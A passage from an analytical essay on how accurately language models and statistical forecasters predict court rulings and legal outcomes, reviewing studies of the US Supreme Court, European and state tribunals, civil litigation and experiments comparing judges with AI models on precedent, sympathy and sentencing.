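A litigant considering a settlement after the hearing can use the 82% forecast. The 71% forecast is a closer guide for an AI system choosing how to act before any dispute exists, but even that forecast used information the system wouldn't have: the lower court's decision, the briefs from both sides, and the fact that the court had agreed to take the case.

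The version without oral argument also suggests that the case summaries leaked little about the rulings. Llama 3.1 could not have memorised the rulings, because it came out in July 2024, before the term began. But Stiglitz describes the models that prepared the summaries only as frontier models. If any of them had trained on text from after the rulings, its description of a case's stakes might have hinted at the result. The version without oral argument relied most heavily on those descriptions, and it could not beat the always-reverse rule.

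### Controversial cases were easier

The model was right in 90% of the cases decided in June, when the court tends to release its most contested rulings, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May. It predicted individual votes best in cases that ended 6–3. Stiglitz's explanation is that cases that divide the country also tend to divide the justices along familiar ideological lines, whereas a technical dispute may give no such clue to how they will vote. The winner of that term's FantasySCOTUS contest similarly told The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that technical cases about statutes are generally harder to predict than high-profile constitutional ones.

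When the clues are weak, the model predicts reversal by default. Stiglitz reports that it identified only one of the six unanimous affirmances and neither of the two 5–4 affirmances. His breakdown by vote margin implies fewer errors in unanimous cases, so the exact count is uncertain. Relying on the base rate makes sense for a forecaster who wants a high score, but it is less useful to someone who won in the lower court and wants to know whether the ruling will stand.

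The model was right in 11 of 12 cases on judicial power, 12 of 16 on economic activity and 6 of 10 on criminal procedure. Perhaps the law of criminal procedure leaves more to the justices' discretion. Stiglitz also considers the possibility that defendants facing prison pursue arguments so unlikely to succeed that a company would drop them. With so few cases, the difference might be due to chance, since 6 out of 10 is consistent with a long-run accuracy between about 26% and 88%.

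### General-purpose models and the 6–3 habit

Most people who ask an AI system about a case will use a general model that wasn't trained specifically on the justices' votes. In work that Stiglitz cites, Amit Haim and colleagues used several such models to predict the 2023 term's cases, and the models got 76% to 82% right. The FantasySCOTUS crowd got 83% right that term. However, the court had issued those rulings by mid-2024, so any model trained later may have had them in its training data.

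In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case from the 2025 term. All four models came out before the term's first rulings, so they could not have memorised the answers. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the court's ordinary ideological alignment and required no analysis of the case.

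For example, imagine a forecaster who knows only that the court has six conservative justices and three liberal ones, and which side conservatives would usually favour in each case. She always predicts that this side will win 6–3. If it does, she gets all nine votes right. If it wins 5–4 because one conservative changes sides, she gets eight. If it wins unanimously, she still gets six votes and the correct winner, although she has misunderstood the case. She does badly only when most of the conservatives vote the other way. Her average over a term might look respectable, and it would be hard to tell from that average that she knew so little about the cases.

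A better test is whether a model beats a forecaster like her. Feldman sets up such comparisons for the 2025 term, using 56 signed decisions and 495 votes. He compares measures of oral argument with the justices' ideology scores, with combinations of the two, and with always picking the petitioner, the party that asked the court to hear the case. Historically, picking the petitioner has been right at least 66% of the time.

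Stillwell and Harrington also found that the models predicted too many ideological splits, most often in politically prominent cases that the court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds. The legal commentator Sarah Isgur describes a similar result for the previous term in Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. She gave a popular AI model the briefs from each case. The model predicted that 21% of rulings would be unanimous and 42% would be 6–3, but 42% were unanimous and 15% were 6–3.

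Isgur concludes from this that language models are bad at predicting outcomes, but her figures support a narrower conclusion, because a model that predicts 6–3 when the court rules 9–0 may still have the right winner. The figures do suggest that the model had not memorised the results, since it would then have predicted far more unanimous rulings. One possible cause of the error is that newspapers and commentators write much more about the 6–3 cases than about unanimous rulings on, say, the deadline for an appeal. A model trained on such coverage could easily overestimate how often the justices split, though none of these tests establishes that this caused the error.

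If an AI system is used to predict what a court would judge wrongful, an error in the predicted vote split matters even when the predicted winner is correct. A 9–0 ruling is likely to outlast a change in the court's membership. A system that mistakes it for a 6–3 ruling would treat a settled question as contested.

### Predictions made in advance

The Economist forecasts pending cases with SCOTUSbot, an AI tool that makes predictions using a "digital twin" of each justice, built from votes, speeches and writings. Its article *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (May 2026) gave forecasts for several cases. SCOTUSbot predicted that President Trump would lose 8–1 in his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, and 7–2 or 6–3 over the dismissal of Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve.

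Trump did lose the citizenship case, but that outcome was easy to predict. Feldman recounts that a Washington Post analysis described the administration's chances as extremely low even before the argument. The exact line-up of justices was much harder to predict. The Economist describes two earlier versions of the bot as "reasonably accurate", which is hard to compare with the percentages above.

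Human forecasters could compete with the bot in Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, a public contest on some of the term's most consequential cases. But ideology is most informative in prominent cases, so a good score on them would not carry over to the rest of the docket.

National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) reports a small experiment on a case that was harder to predict. Police investigating a bank robbery had got a warrant for Google's records of which phones were near the bank, and the data led them to Okello Chatrie. He argued that the search violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Of the 15 appeals court judges who heard the case, 14 had voted to uphold the decision to allow the evidence, but they disagreed about why.

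After the Supreme Court's hearing, the experimenters gave three commercial legal AI tools, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, the same instructions and documents, including the main briefs and the argument transcript. All three predicted a reversal in Chatrie's favour, two by 5–4 and the third by 7–2. The experimenters published the forecasts on June 17, 2026, while the case was pending.

The court then ruled 6–3 that the government's acquisition of the location records was a search, as Feldman reports. None of the tools had predicted the exact count, but all had predicted that Chatrie would win on the main constitutional question. That is impressive because the Associated Press had reported after the hearing that the justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants. The two 5–4 forecasts also departed from the usual split, with the conservatives Roberts and Gorsuch joining the three liberals.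 All three tools emphasised Gorsuch's interest in property rights.

Still, someone who always predicted reversal would also have predicted a win for Chatrie. The experimenters ran each tool once on a single case, which they acknowledge cannot establish accuracy. The experiment does show that a general tool given the transcript can produce a specific, plausible forecast that departs from the ideological default.

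### What each kind of forecaster has to go on

The general models seem to rely mainly on the justices' reputations, although the Chatrie forecasts suggest that they can also use a justice's known legal views. Relying on reputations works well in ideological cases but causes errors in the many unanimous ones. Stiglitz's specialised model has learned that the court tends to reverse and how the justices' questions relate to their votes. The FantasySCOTUS players can use all of this information, as well as commentary and the time the court takes to decide. This may be why they predict individual votes better than any model tested on the same term.

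These results are hard to compare because the tests covered different Court terms and gave the forecasters different information. Even under equal conditions, a single term provides a small sample. Bomboy (2026) counts 59 cases heard in the 2025 term in *The Supreme Court in review*, so two models that score 75% and 80% on all of them differ by three cases.

Newer language models may do better, but a fair test has to wait for rulings they could not have read in training. A model trained after the 2025 term ended on June 30, 2026, may have read that term's rulings. The court was due to start hearing the next suitable set of cases on October 5, 2026, and will probably not decide most of them until 2027.

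## How well do they forecast other courts and ordinary disputes?

Supreme courts decide a tiny share of legal disputes. Far more are decided by a tribunal, trial judge or administrative board, or settled by the parties. Fewer good studies have tested forecasts of these disputes, and their results are mixed. Language models do much better once someone else has established the facts, but that is too late for anyone who wants to know in advance whether an act is wrongful.

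### Freedom of expression in Strasbourg

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model is much stronger than those used in the early studies of the court. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict freedom of expression only if the restriction is provided for by law, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 had to predict whether the court had found a violation and explain its answer.

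The model was right in 17 or 18 of 22 cases (77% to 82%), depending on its instructions. The court had found a violation in 17 of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have been right 77% of the time.

That is a poor result given how much help the model had. It read the court's own account of the facts, which can reveal the verdict, and a list of the precedents the court cited in its reasoning, which could also hint at it. Roughly half of the 30 cases in the full collection came out early enough for the model to have trained on them. Still, with 22 cases the margin of error is about 17 points, so the model may have some skill that the test was too small to detect.

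Three senior law students compared the model's explanations with the court's own reasoning and rated how thoroughly each one covered the steps of the legal test. The explanations averaged 3.95 out of 5 when the model had no guidance on how to reason and 4.45 when a legal expert had written out the steps, but its predictions were no more accurate with the expert's steps. Explanations for correct predictions averaged 4.27, and those for wrong ones averaged 4.20.

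Raina and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning does not indicate whether the prediction is right, but their evidence is suggestive at best. Only about a dozen of the 60 rated explanations accompanied a wrong prediction, and nearly all the ratings were near the top of the scale. The students also agreed on exact scores only slightly more often than chance. The study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, these data provide no evidence that users can spot a wrong forecast by its weak explanation.

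One case concerned a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Türkiye. The Strasbourg court held that the restriction was proportionate, accepting that prison staff could not reasonably check large amounts of such material for hidden messages. The model's analysis missed this practical point, an error that better reasoning might have fixed. The model also leaned towards calling the restriction unlawful, partly because a lower Turkish court had done so, although a higher court had overturned that decision. The Strasbourg court accepted that the restriction was lawful because the parties did not dispute it, but the model's input did not include that fact, and better reasoning could not have supplied it.

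### Injured workers in North Carolina

A much larger study shows how much a forecast depends on the stage of the dispute at which the model makes it. *Predicting Workers’ Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models* (Manathunga and Doan, 2026) used records from the North Carolina Industrial Commission, which decides disputes over benefits for workplace injuries. Each decision lists the issues for the hearing to resolve, then sets out findings of fact based on medical records and testimony, and ends with an award.

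The researchers asked eight language models who had won, first from the issues alone and then from the findings of fact alone. They removed names, dates and places from both. They also trained older kinds of text classifier on about 80% of the cases. The table shows accuracy on the remaining cases, about 1,200 for the issues and 2,800 for the findings.

| Forecaster | From the issues | From the findings of fact |
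|---|---|---|
| Always "the worker won" | 63% | 65% |
| Best trained classifier | 69% | 77% |
| Eight language models, average | 51% | 84% |
| Best language model | 55% | 88% |

The eight language models, without training on such cases, beat the simple guess by almost 20 points on average when they were given the findings of fact. All eight did worse than the guess when they were given only the issues.

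Manathunga and Doan assume for their purposes that the findings exist before the hearing and only take effort to uncover. The injury does exist before the hearing, but the models read findings that the commission writes after weighing the testimony, and this text often comes close to settling the claim. One sample records a doctor's view that the nodules on a worker's hands were unrelated to his accident, and adds that the doctor confirmed this under questioning. A reader who knows almost no law could probably guess that a claim for treating the hands was denied. The 84% therefore measures how well the models can infer an award from the findings that justify it.

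The 51% figure is too pessimistic. A worker deciding whether to dispute a refusal knows what happened and has an accident report and medical records. The list of issues contains almost none of this information. A fair forecast would use what both sides know before the hearing, and its accuracy would probably fall between the two figures.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was right only 38% of the time when predicting from the issues, because it predicted that the worker would lose in nearly every case. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 53% with the standard instruction and 38% with a blunter one. The models had no information showing that this commission usually finds for the worker, and several predicted the opposite. The trained classifiers avoided this mistake because they learned the base rate from past cases. Giving a language model the workers' win rate might remove much of its deficit. These models were fairly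 old, with training data that ended in August 2024 at the latest, but a newer one would lack the same information.

Manathunga and Doan describe a 2024 study by Cao, Chen and Quan that used a larger collection, more than 300,000 documents from a Chinese court, to predict whether plaintiffs had won disputes that exposed insurers to risk. It tested models on the Chinese text and on English translations. The documents recorded the outcomes, so leakage is a risk there too. Manathunga and Doan do not report the models' accuracy, and the figures in this section all come from American and European courts.

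### When the answer depends on the judge

Even a forecaster with all the facts of a case may not know which judge will decide it. Zambrano used the French custody rulings to find out how much this matters. A language model extracted the features of each case, and conventional statistical models then predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano trained some of these statistical models on a single judge's past rulings and a general model on rulings by many judges.

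The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of about 93 out of 100, compared with 83 for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The single-judge models did not transfer well to other judges. These results suggest that judges apply the law differently, because otherwise the extra examples should have helped and a model of one judge should have worked for others.

The ten-point gap probably overstates the effect of the typical judge. It is the difference between the best of many specialised models and one general model, and a judge who nearly always chooses the mother is easy to predict. Zambrano also chose this area of law because it leaves judges so much freedom. The French Civil Code lists factors that a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but it does not rank them or favour any arrangement. Judges probably differ less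 where a statute gives a definite answer.

Disagreement between judges still puts a ceiling on accuracy that no improvement in language models can raise. Suppose that a share $q$ of the judges who might hear a case would rule for the mother, and that the court assigns the judge at random. A forecaster who knows $q$ but not the judge can be right with a probability of at most

$$\max(q,\,1-q).$$

If 70 out of 100 judges would choose the mother, a forecaster who doesn't know which judge will hear the case can be right at most 70% of the time, however much they know about the family. A parent's lawyer may do better by learning the judge's name before the hearing, but an AI system that has to choose an action months before anyone sues can't know it. Because the court has no single verdict to predict in such a case, the most the system can truthfully report is that 70% of judges would rule one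 way.

### How much can anyone know in advance?

The studies so far start from cases that a court decided, and most use text that the court wrote. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, avoided both problems. They collected 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and court orders. For each document, they forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on record by then. They left out the filing that recorded the outcome and everything else filed that day or later.

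The forecasts came from gradient-boosted decision trees, not a language model. This method adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. A language model extracted details from each document, such as the area of law and the damages claimed, and wrote a short summary. The trees also used the results of the most similar earlier cases and the records of the judges and law firms. Lera and colleagues trained the trees on the earliest 80% of cases and tested them on the rest.

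The forecast was correct for 61% of the test documents. Always predicting a settlement would have been correct for 45%, so the model made about 29% fewer errors than that baseline. Long cases contribute more documents than short ones and are harder to predict, so accuracy per case may be somewhat higher.

The model was more accurate than its average when it was nearly certain. When it gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and its forecasts of a loss at the same confidence were right 95% of the time. But only about one document in twenty received such a forecast. A system that acted only on these forecasts would seldom be wrong here, but it would have to ask for help with nearly all the documents.

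To measure the uncertainty in each forecast, Lera and colleagues used its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each of the three outcomes. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.10 when it considers all three outcomes equally likely. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80, which is close to the average in this study. By this measure, injury and other tort claims were the easiest to predict. Business, intellectual property and property disputes were the hardest, and cases with a corporation on either side were harder than those between individuals.

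Lera and colleagues compared the full model with one that used only basic facts, such as the types of court and party. The extra information raised accuracy from 58% to 61%, but the gain came from the easier cases. Among the most predictable documents, the two models rarely disagreed, and when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time. Among the least predictable ones, they disagreed on 45% of documents and were right about equally often.

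Forecasts also became no more certain as filings accumulated, once the researchers accounted for each case's final length. Cases that would last a long time were already harder to predict on the first day.

Lera and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish that the law leaves these outcomes open. The parties may have evidence that never enters the record, and what they know about each other's finances or nerve may determine whether they settle. The method could also miss information that is in the record. It represents the text of a whole case mainly by a few numbers and by comparison with similar cases, so one decisive admission in a new filing might barely change the forecast. A strong language model reading the full documents might notice it. The 61% is therefore a lower limit on how predictable these lawsuits are.

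Information about judges and law firms added little here, which seems to conflict with the French results, but the two studies measured different things. Lera and colleagues summarised each judge by experience and past results in similar cases, while Zambrano trained separate models on individual judges in a field chosen because it gives judges discretion. Many American lawsuits also settle, so no judge decides them.

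### Why litigated cases are unusually uncertain

Courts see a peculiar sample of disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the parties to a clear case will usually settle it, which leaves the courts with the close ones. Their reasoning starts from the cost of a trial. Let $J$ be the amount at stake, $p_P$ and $p_D$ the plaintiff's and defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, and $C_P$ and $C_D$ what each would spend on a trial. If settling is free, the plaintiff will accept anything above $p_PJ-C_P$, and the defendant will pay anything up to $p_DJ+C_D$. They can't find an acceptable price only if

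$$p_P-p_D>\frac{C_P+C_D}{J}.$$

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The parties will go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chances exceeds the defendant's by more than 30 percentage points. When a claim is hopeless, both estimates are near zero and can't differ by that much. When the case is close, she might reasonably think she has a 70% chance while he thinks she has 35%. Trials should therefore cluster around close cases, and in the limit plaintiffs should win about half of all trials.

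According to Stiglitz, the prediction holds only if both sides can predict outcomes fairly well and have about the same amount at stake. The stakes are unequal when, for example, a defendant facing prison has far more to lose than the prosecutor.

Researchers have usually tested the theory by counting how often plaintiffs win. Stiglitz points out that this can mislead, because plaintiffs would also win half the time if half the cases were certain wins and half were certain losses, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The test should instead use the plaintiff's chance of winning each case beforehand, which a calibrated model can estimate.

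Stiglitz therefore examined his model's forecasts for the Supreme Court's 2024 term. The estimated chance of reversal averaged 65%, ranging from an average of 54% in criminal procedure cases to 69% in cases on economic activity. Many cases were near 50%, and very few were close to certain for either side. He concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein, after accounting for the court's tendency to take cases it wants to reverse.

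The pattern fits the theory, but it could also have other causes. The Supreme Court has little reason to choose easy cases, so its docket would be full of close questions even if litigants never settled. A calibrated model that can't tell cases apart will also give most of them a middling probability. There were only 56 cases, and the forecasts used the justices' questions at the hearing, which the parties had not heard when they decided whether to settle. Stiglitz proposes a stronger test, which would compare forecasts for litigated cases with forecasts for cases that the parties dropped or settled.

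The civil litigation study comes closer to such a test because it includes settlements. Its results support only part of Priest and Klein's theory. About a third of the most uncertain documents came from cases that eventually settled, compared with more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty, which fits the theory. But only about a quarter of the clearest documents came from cases that settled, although the theory says these cases should settle most readily.

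Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases are never really contested. A defendant who is bound to lose may not respond, so the court enters a default judgment, and a judge may quickly dismiss a hopeless claim. The measure also produces part of the pattern, because the model's near-certain forecasts were mostly of wins and losses. Some settlements also appear in court records only as dismissals, which the study counted as losses for the plaintiff.

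Clear cases end early, however they end, so most cases still pending after a year or two were uncertain from the start. Appeals filter these cases further, and the Supreme Court filters them again when it chooses which to hear. The difficulty of the remaining cases may partly explain why a model barely beats the base rate there.

### From lawsuits to everyday questions

Most easy cases are filtered out long before anyone files a claim. Most people who borrow a neighbour's ladder return it, and most who break it pay for it, because everyone involved knows how a dispute would be decided. If an AI system mostly faces questions like these, it could be right much more often than tests on court cases suggest.

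Tests built from court rulings can't show how accurately a model predicts disputes that never reach court. For example, a system might have to predict whether an act would count as wrongful in 1,000 situations, of which 950 are clear and 50 are close enough to reach a court. If one model is right on 99% of the clear situations and another on 80%, and both are right on 60% of the close ones, the first is right 97% of the time overall and the second 79%. Both would score 60% on a test built from court rulings.

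Court records cannot distinguish between the two models, because no court ruled on the 950. A researcher also can't assume that an act was acceptable because nobody sued over it. The victim may have been unable to afford a lawyer, may have lost too little to justify a claim, or may never have discovered who was responsible. A model that learned to treat the absence of a lawsuit as approval would make the most mistakes about wrongs against people who rarely sue.

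Some everyday questions may also be harder for an AI system than for a person. In the civil litigation study, the best clue to how a case would end was how similar earlier cases had ended. People have long borrowed things like ladders, but an AI agent that negotiates with thousands of strangers at once, or copies itself onto another company's computers, may be doing something with few earlier cases for comparison. Such acts may reach a court only years later, or never, so the lack of a ruling would not mean that the answer had been easy to predict.

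## Do models apply legal rules and standards as judges do?

Where courts have not yet ruled on anything similar, an AI system can't extrapolate from past outcomes and has to work out what the law requires. How hard that is depends partly on whether the law is a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 70 mph, settles in advance what drivers may do, and anyone with a speedometer can apply it. A standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves much of that to whoever judges the case afterwards. A judge or jury deciding whether 60 mph was reasonable on a foggy evening has to weigh the visibility, the traffic and perhaps the driver's reason for hurrying.

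Rules and standards differ in degree. Speed limits have exceptions for ambulances, and a court that hears enough fog cases may develop something close to a rule about fog. But a clear rule usually gives one right answer, while two careful judges can disagree about how to apply a standard without either making a mistake.

Good application can produce bad predictions even under a rule. A driver who did 75 broke the limit, yet she may win because the police officer never came to court. Suppose that a court reaches the legally correct result in a share $a$ of its cases and a model works out the correct result in a share $m$. If each case has only two possible outcomes and the mistakes of the court and the model are unrelated, the model predicts the court's decision with probability

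$$am+(1-a)(1-m).$$

A model that never misapplies the law has $m=1$, so its accuracy as a forecaster is $a$. If the court gets the law right 80% of the time, the model will correctly predict 80% of the court's decisions. A forecaster that knows less law could do better by learning when the court tends to depart from the law.

### What legal benchmarks score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. The best-known one for legal reasoning is *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), which has 162 tasks, many of them written by lawyers and law professors. Its prototype, *LegalBench* (2022), took its categories from the steps American law students learn: find the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts, and draw the conclusion. The full version covers each of these steps and adds tasks on interpreting texts such as contracts and on understanding legal argument.

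One task is to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that the statement is true. In a typical item, the issue is whether a woman was ill, and the evidence is that she told somebody she felt unwell. The right answer is that this is hearsay. If the evidence were instead that she had a fever, it would not be hearsay, because a fever isn't a statement.

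A computer can score such answers by comparing them with a key. Some tasks have far more of one answer than the other, so Guha and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on each label. If 80 of 100 items have the answer "no", a model that always says "no" has a plain accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. For the application step, where the model has to explain its reasoning, people with legal training check whether the explanation contains errors and whether it draws any inferences from the facts, since a model could avoid errors by restating the rule and stating a result.

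These scores measure how well models apply the law under favourable conditions. The question supplies facts that the parties would contest in a real dispute, and most items have a single answer that the task's writers agreed on. No court ruled on the example of the woman's illness. A perfect score would mean that the model agrees with competent lawyers about fairly clear questions. That is useful for filling gaps in an AI system's instructions, but it is not evidence about what any judge will do.

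Newer evaluations have moved towards questions without an answer key. In Salinas et al. (2026), law professors compared anonymous pairs of answers to legal questions, some written by their colleagues and some by language models, and tended to prefer the models' answers. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. This is striking in a field where the quality of an answer depends on careful argument, but the study concerns teaching, and a professor can admire an explanation of negligence without having a view on whether a jury would follow it. Salinas et al. propose extending the test to more models by having another language model grade the answers, which would save the professors' time but make the scores even less direct evidence of how a court would rule.

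A model with a high score can also give unstable answers. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could help interpret disputed words in legal texts. Small changes in a question's format could lead to very different conclusions, and the models' answers differed from those of people who had considered similar questions. Judges have already tried using models this way. In one insurance case, a federal appeals judge asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He found the answer helpful, although the case was decided on other grounds. If the answer to such a question changes with its format, a single reply is weak evidence of what the word means or of how the model would answer if asked again.

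Independent testing has become more urgent because there are so many legal AI products. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* describes a proposal by Daniel Ho and his coauthors to plan benchmarks around the institutions that would have to run them. Where funding allows, a neutral public body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could run the benchmarks. But that body would need judges as well as test questions to find out whether models decide cases as judges do.

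### The war crimes appeal

In an experiment for *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges read fictitious briefs on one easily understood point of law.

The researchers varied two features of the file. The precedent, an earlier ruling on the same point, either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. The file also portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, through details irrelevant to the legal question. This gave four versions of the case, and each judge decided only one.

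The precedent had no detectable effect. The defendant's character had a large effect, with the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differing by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more.

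The same researchers later gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, report the opposite pattern. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024.

| Who decided the appeal | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
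|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who decides by legal rules and precedents alone. They tried to make it less formalist by changing its instructions. Some of their attempts appear in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and the two researchers lightly edited. When they told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. When they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, its answers were still formalist.

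The request for a prediction matters most here because it separates deciding a case from predicting how judges would decide it. GPT-4o could have applied the law strictly when acting as the judge and still predicted that real judges would be more lenient to a sympathetic defendant. It didn't predict this, which suggests that it lacked an accurate picture of how judges behave or couldn't use the one it had. The law professors made the same mistake. The summary's conclusion that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture goes well beyond what a few prompts to one model can establish.

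An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this kind of failure. For example, a court that should uphold every decision it reviews might uphold 90% of those against unsympathetic defendants but only 45% of those against sympathetic ones. If both kinds of defendant are equally common, a strict formalist who always predicts "upheld" will be right 67.5% of the time. A forecaster who knows about the bias and predicts "overturned" for every sympathetic defendant will be right 72.5% of the time, only five points more. Knowing about the bias would improve her probabilities more noticeably. Her Brier score (lower is better) would be about 0.17, compared with 0.22 if she gave every case the average chance.

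### A car accident in two states

The war crimes case depended on a precedent. A second experiment on judges directly compared a rule with a standard in choice of law, the area of law that determines whose law governs a dispute that crosses borders. For *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious case about a car accident.

Judges had to imagine sitting either in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident, or in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and the people involved all lived in the other state. The experiment also varied which side the judges would find more sympathetic. An ideal formalist would ignore sympathy and apply the law of the state where the accident happened when sitting in Wyoming,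 and probably the law of the state where the people lived when sitting in South Dakota.

The judges' decisions gave "at best weak evidence" that the law mattered at all, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. In *Law Matters*, a summary for specialists published by Lutzi (2023), the researchers add that decisions were less predictable than they had expected, even under the seemingly clear rule. Judges who had to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the accident's location anyway. They leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs, but showed no bias towards the more sympathetic party.

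That last result makes it hard to generalise from the war crimes appeal. Sympathy strongly affected one set of judges but had no visible effect on another set deciding a different kind of case. Both experiments were also small. With 61 judges divided into two groups, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points could easily be chance, and with 31 judges the threshold is about 35 points. An effect of precedent or law large enough for most lawyers to think it important could therefore have gone undetected in both. Still, Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed the few direct experiments on the question and found the effect of law "puzzlingly weak" across them.

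Posner and his collaborators gave the car accident case to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of Posner's public lecture in April 2026, contrasts this with the judges, who were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The newer models have evidently not become more like the judges, and if anything they are stricter than the earlier models.

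A perfect score is harder to interpret under the standard than under the rule. For personal injuries, the American standard applies the law of the place where the injury happened unless another state has a more significant relationship to the dispute. A judge who thinks the parties' shared home state is not quite significant enough has made a debatable decision, but not a clear mistake. The researchers count any departure from the law as an error, though they acknowledge that under a standard it may be a use of the discretion the standard allows. The models' perfect score therefore shows that they applied one reading of the standard in every case.

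GPT-5's training data may also have included accounts of the original experiment, which had been in print for years, and these could have helped it give the expected answer. Contamination is less likely to explain the war crimes result, because GPT-4o should have imitated the judges better if it had memorized the published findings.

### Sentencing by judges and by models

Sentencing leaves more room for discretion than either appeal, because a judge usually chooses a number from a wide range. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared how 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases, which involved rape and violence. The researchers prompted the models in three ways: with the case alone, with worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step.

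The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges', and all the models came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The researchers admit that nobody knows the correct sentence, and treat the average as a minimal standard. They argue that a model that does better on this standard will be closer to any plausible correct sentence, and conclude that properly prompted models can be more accurate than human judges.

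The results are interesting, but that conclusion doesn't follow from them. Let $\mu$ be the judges' average sentence and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Let $m$ and $s$ be the same quantities for a model. The judges' average squared distance from their own mean is $\sigma^2$, so by this measure the model comes closer whenever

$$(m-\mu)^2+s^2<\sigma^2.$$

A model whose sentences barely vary will pass the test unless they differ from the judges' average by at least one standard deviation of the judges' sentences. Suppose the judges average 8 years with a standard deviation of 3, and a model always gives 10. Each of its sentences is 2 years longer than the judges' average, but the judges' own sentences typically differ from that average by 3 years, so the model passes.

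A model that does better than the judges on the minimal standard could also be further than they are from the correct sentence. If the correct sentence in this example is 6 years, the model is off by 4 years, while the judges' typical error, computed the same way, is $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}$, or about 3.6 years.

The study is more encouraging about prediction than about accuracy. A forecaster who doesn't know which judge will pass sentence can't have a typical error below $\sigma$, and achieves that error by predicting the average sentence. In the example, $\sigma$ is 3 years. The model that always predicts 10 years has a typical error of 3.6 years, while a randomly chosen judge who assumed a colleague would give the same sentence she would has one of 4.2 years. So a consistent model can predict an unknown judge's sentence better than another judge can, even with a noticeable bias. But it would also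 have to give a range, because the small spread in its own answers doesn't show how widely real sentences vary.

The comparison of spreads is also uneven, because asking one model repeatedly is more like asking one judge on several days than asking 123 judges with different careers and beliefs. Worked examples could reduce the spread further, and move the model's prison sentences towards the judges' average, simply by showing it what range is normal. Because there were only two cases, both serious crimes, it is unclear whether the pattern would hold for theft or fraud.

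### Are the models more faithful to the law, or missing something?

Posner and Saran lean towards thinking that GPT-4o is worse at judging than professional judges. They argue that judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would have bad results is a strength, though it may look like a weakness. They also argue that if GPT-4o decides as law students do, and professional judges are better at judging than students, then GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals.

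The argument from the students is weaker than it sounds. Experienced judges are presumably better than students at running a trial or spotting a lying witness, but that experience may not have improved this particular decision. Spamann and Klöhn chose details about the defendant that were legally irrelevant. A judge who thought those details should count could have said so in her reasons. Because none did, the influence of those details looks more like bias than discretion.

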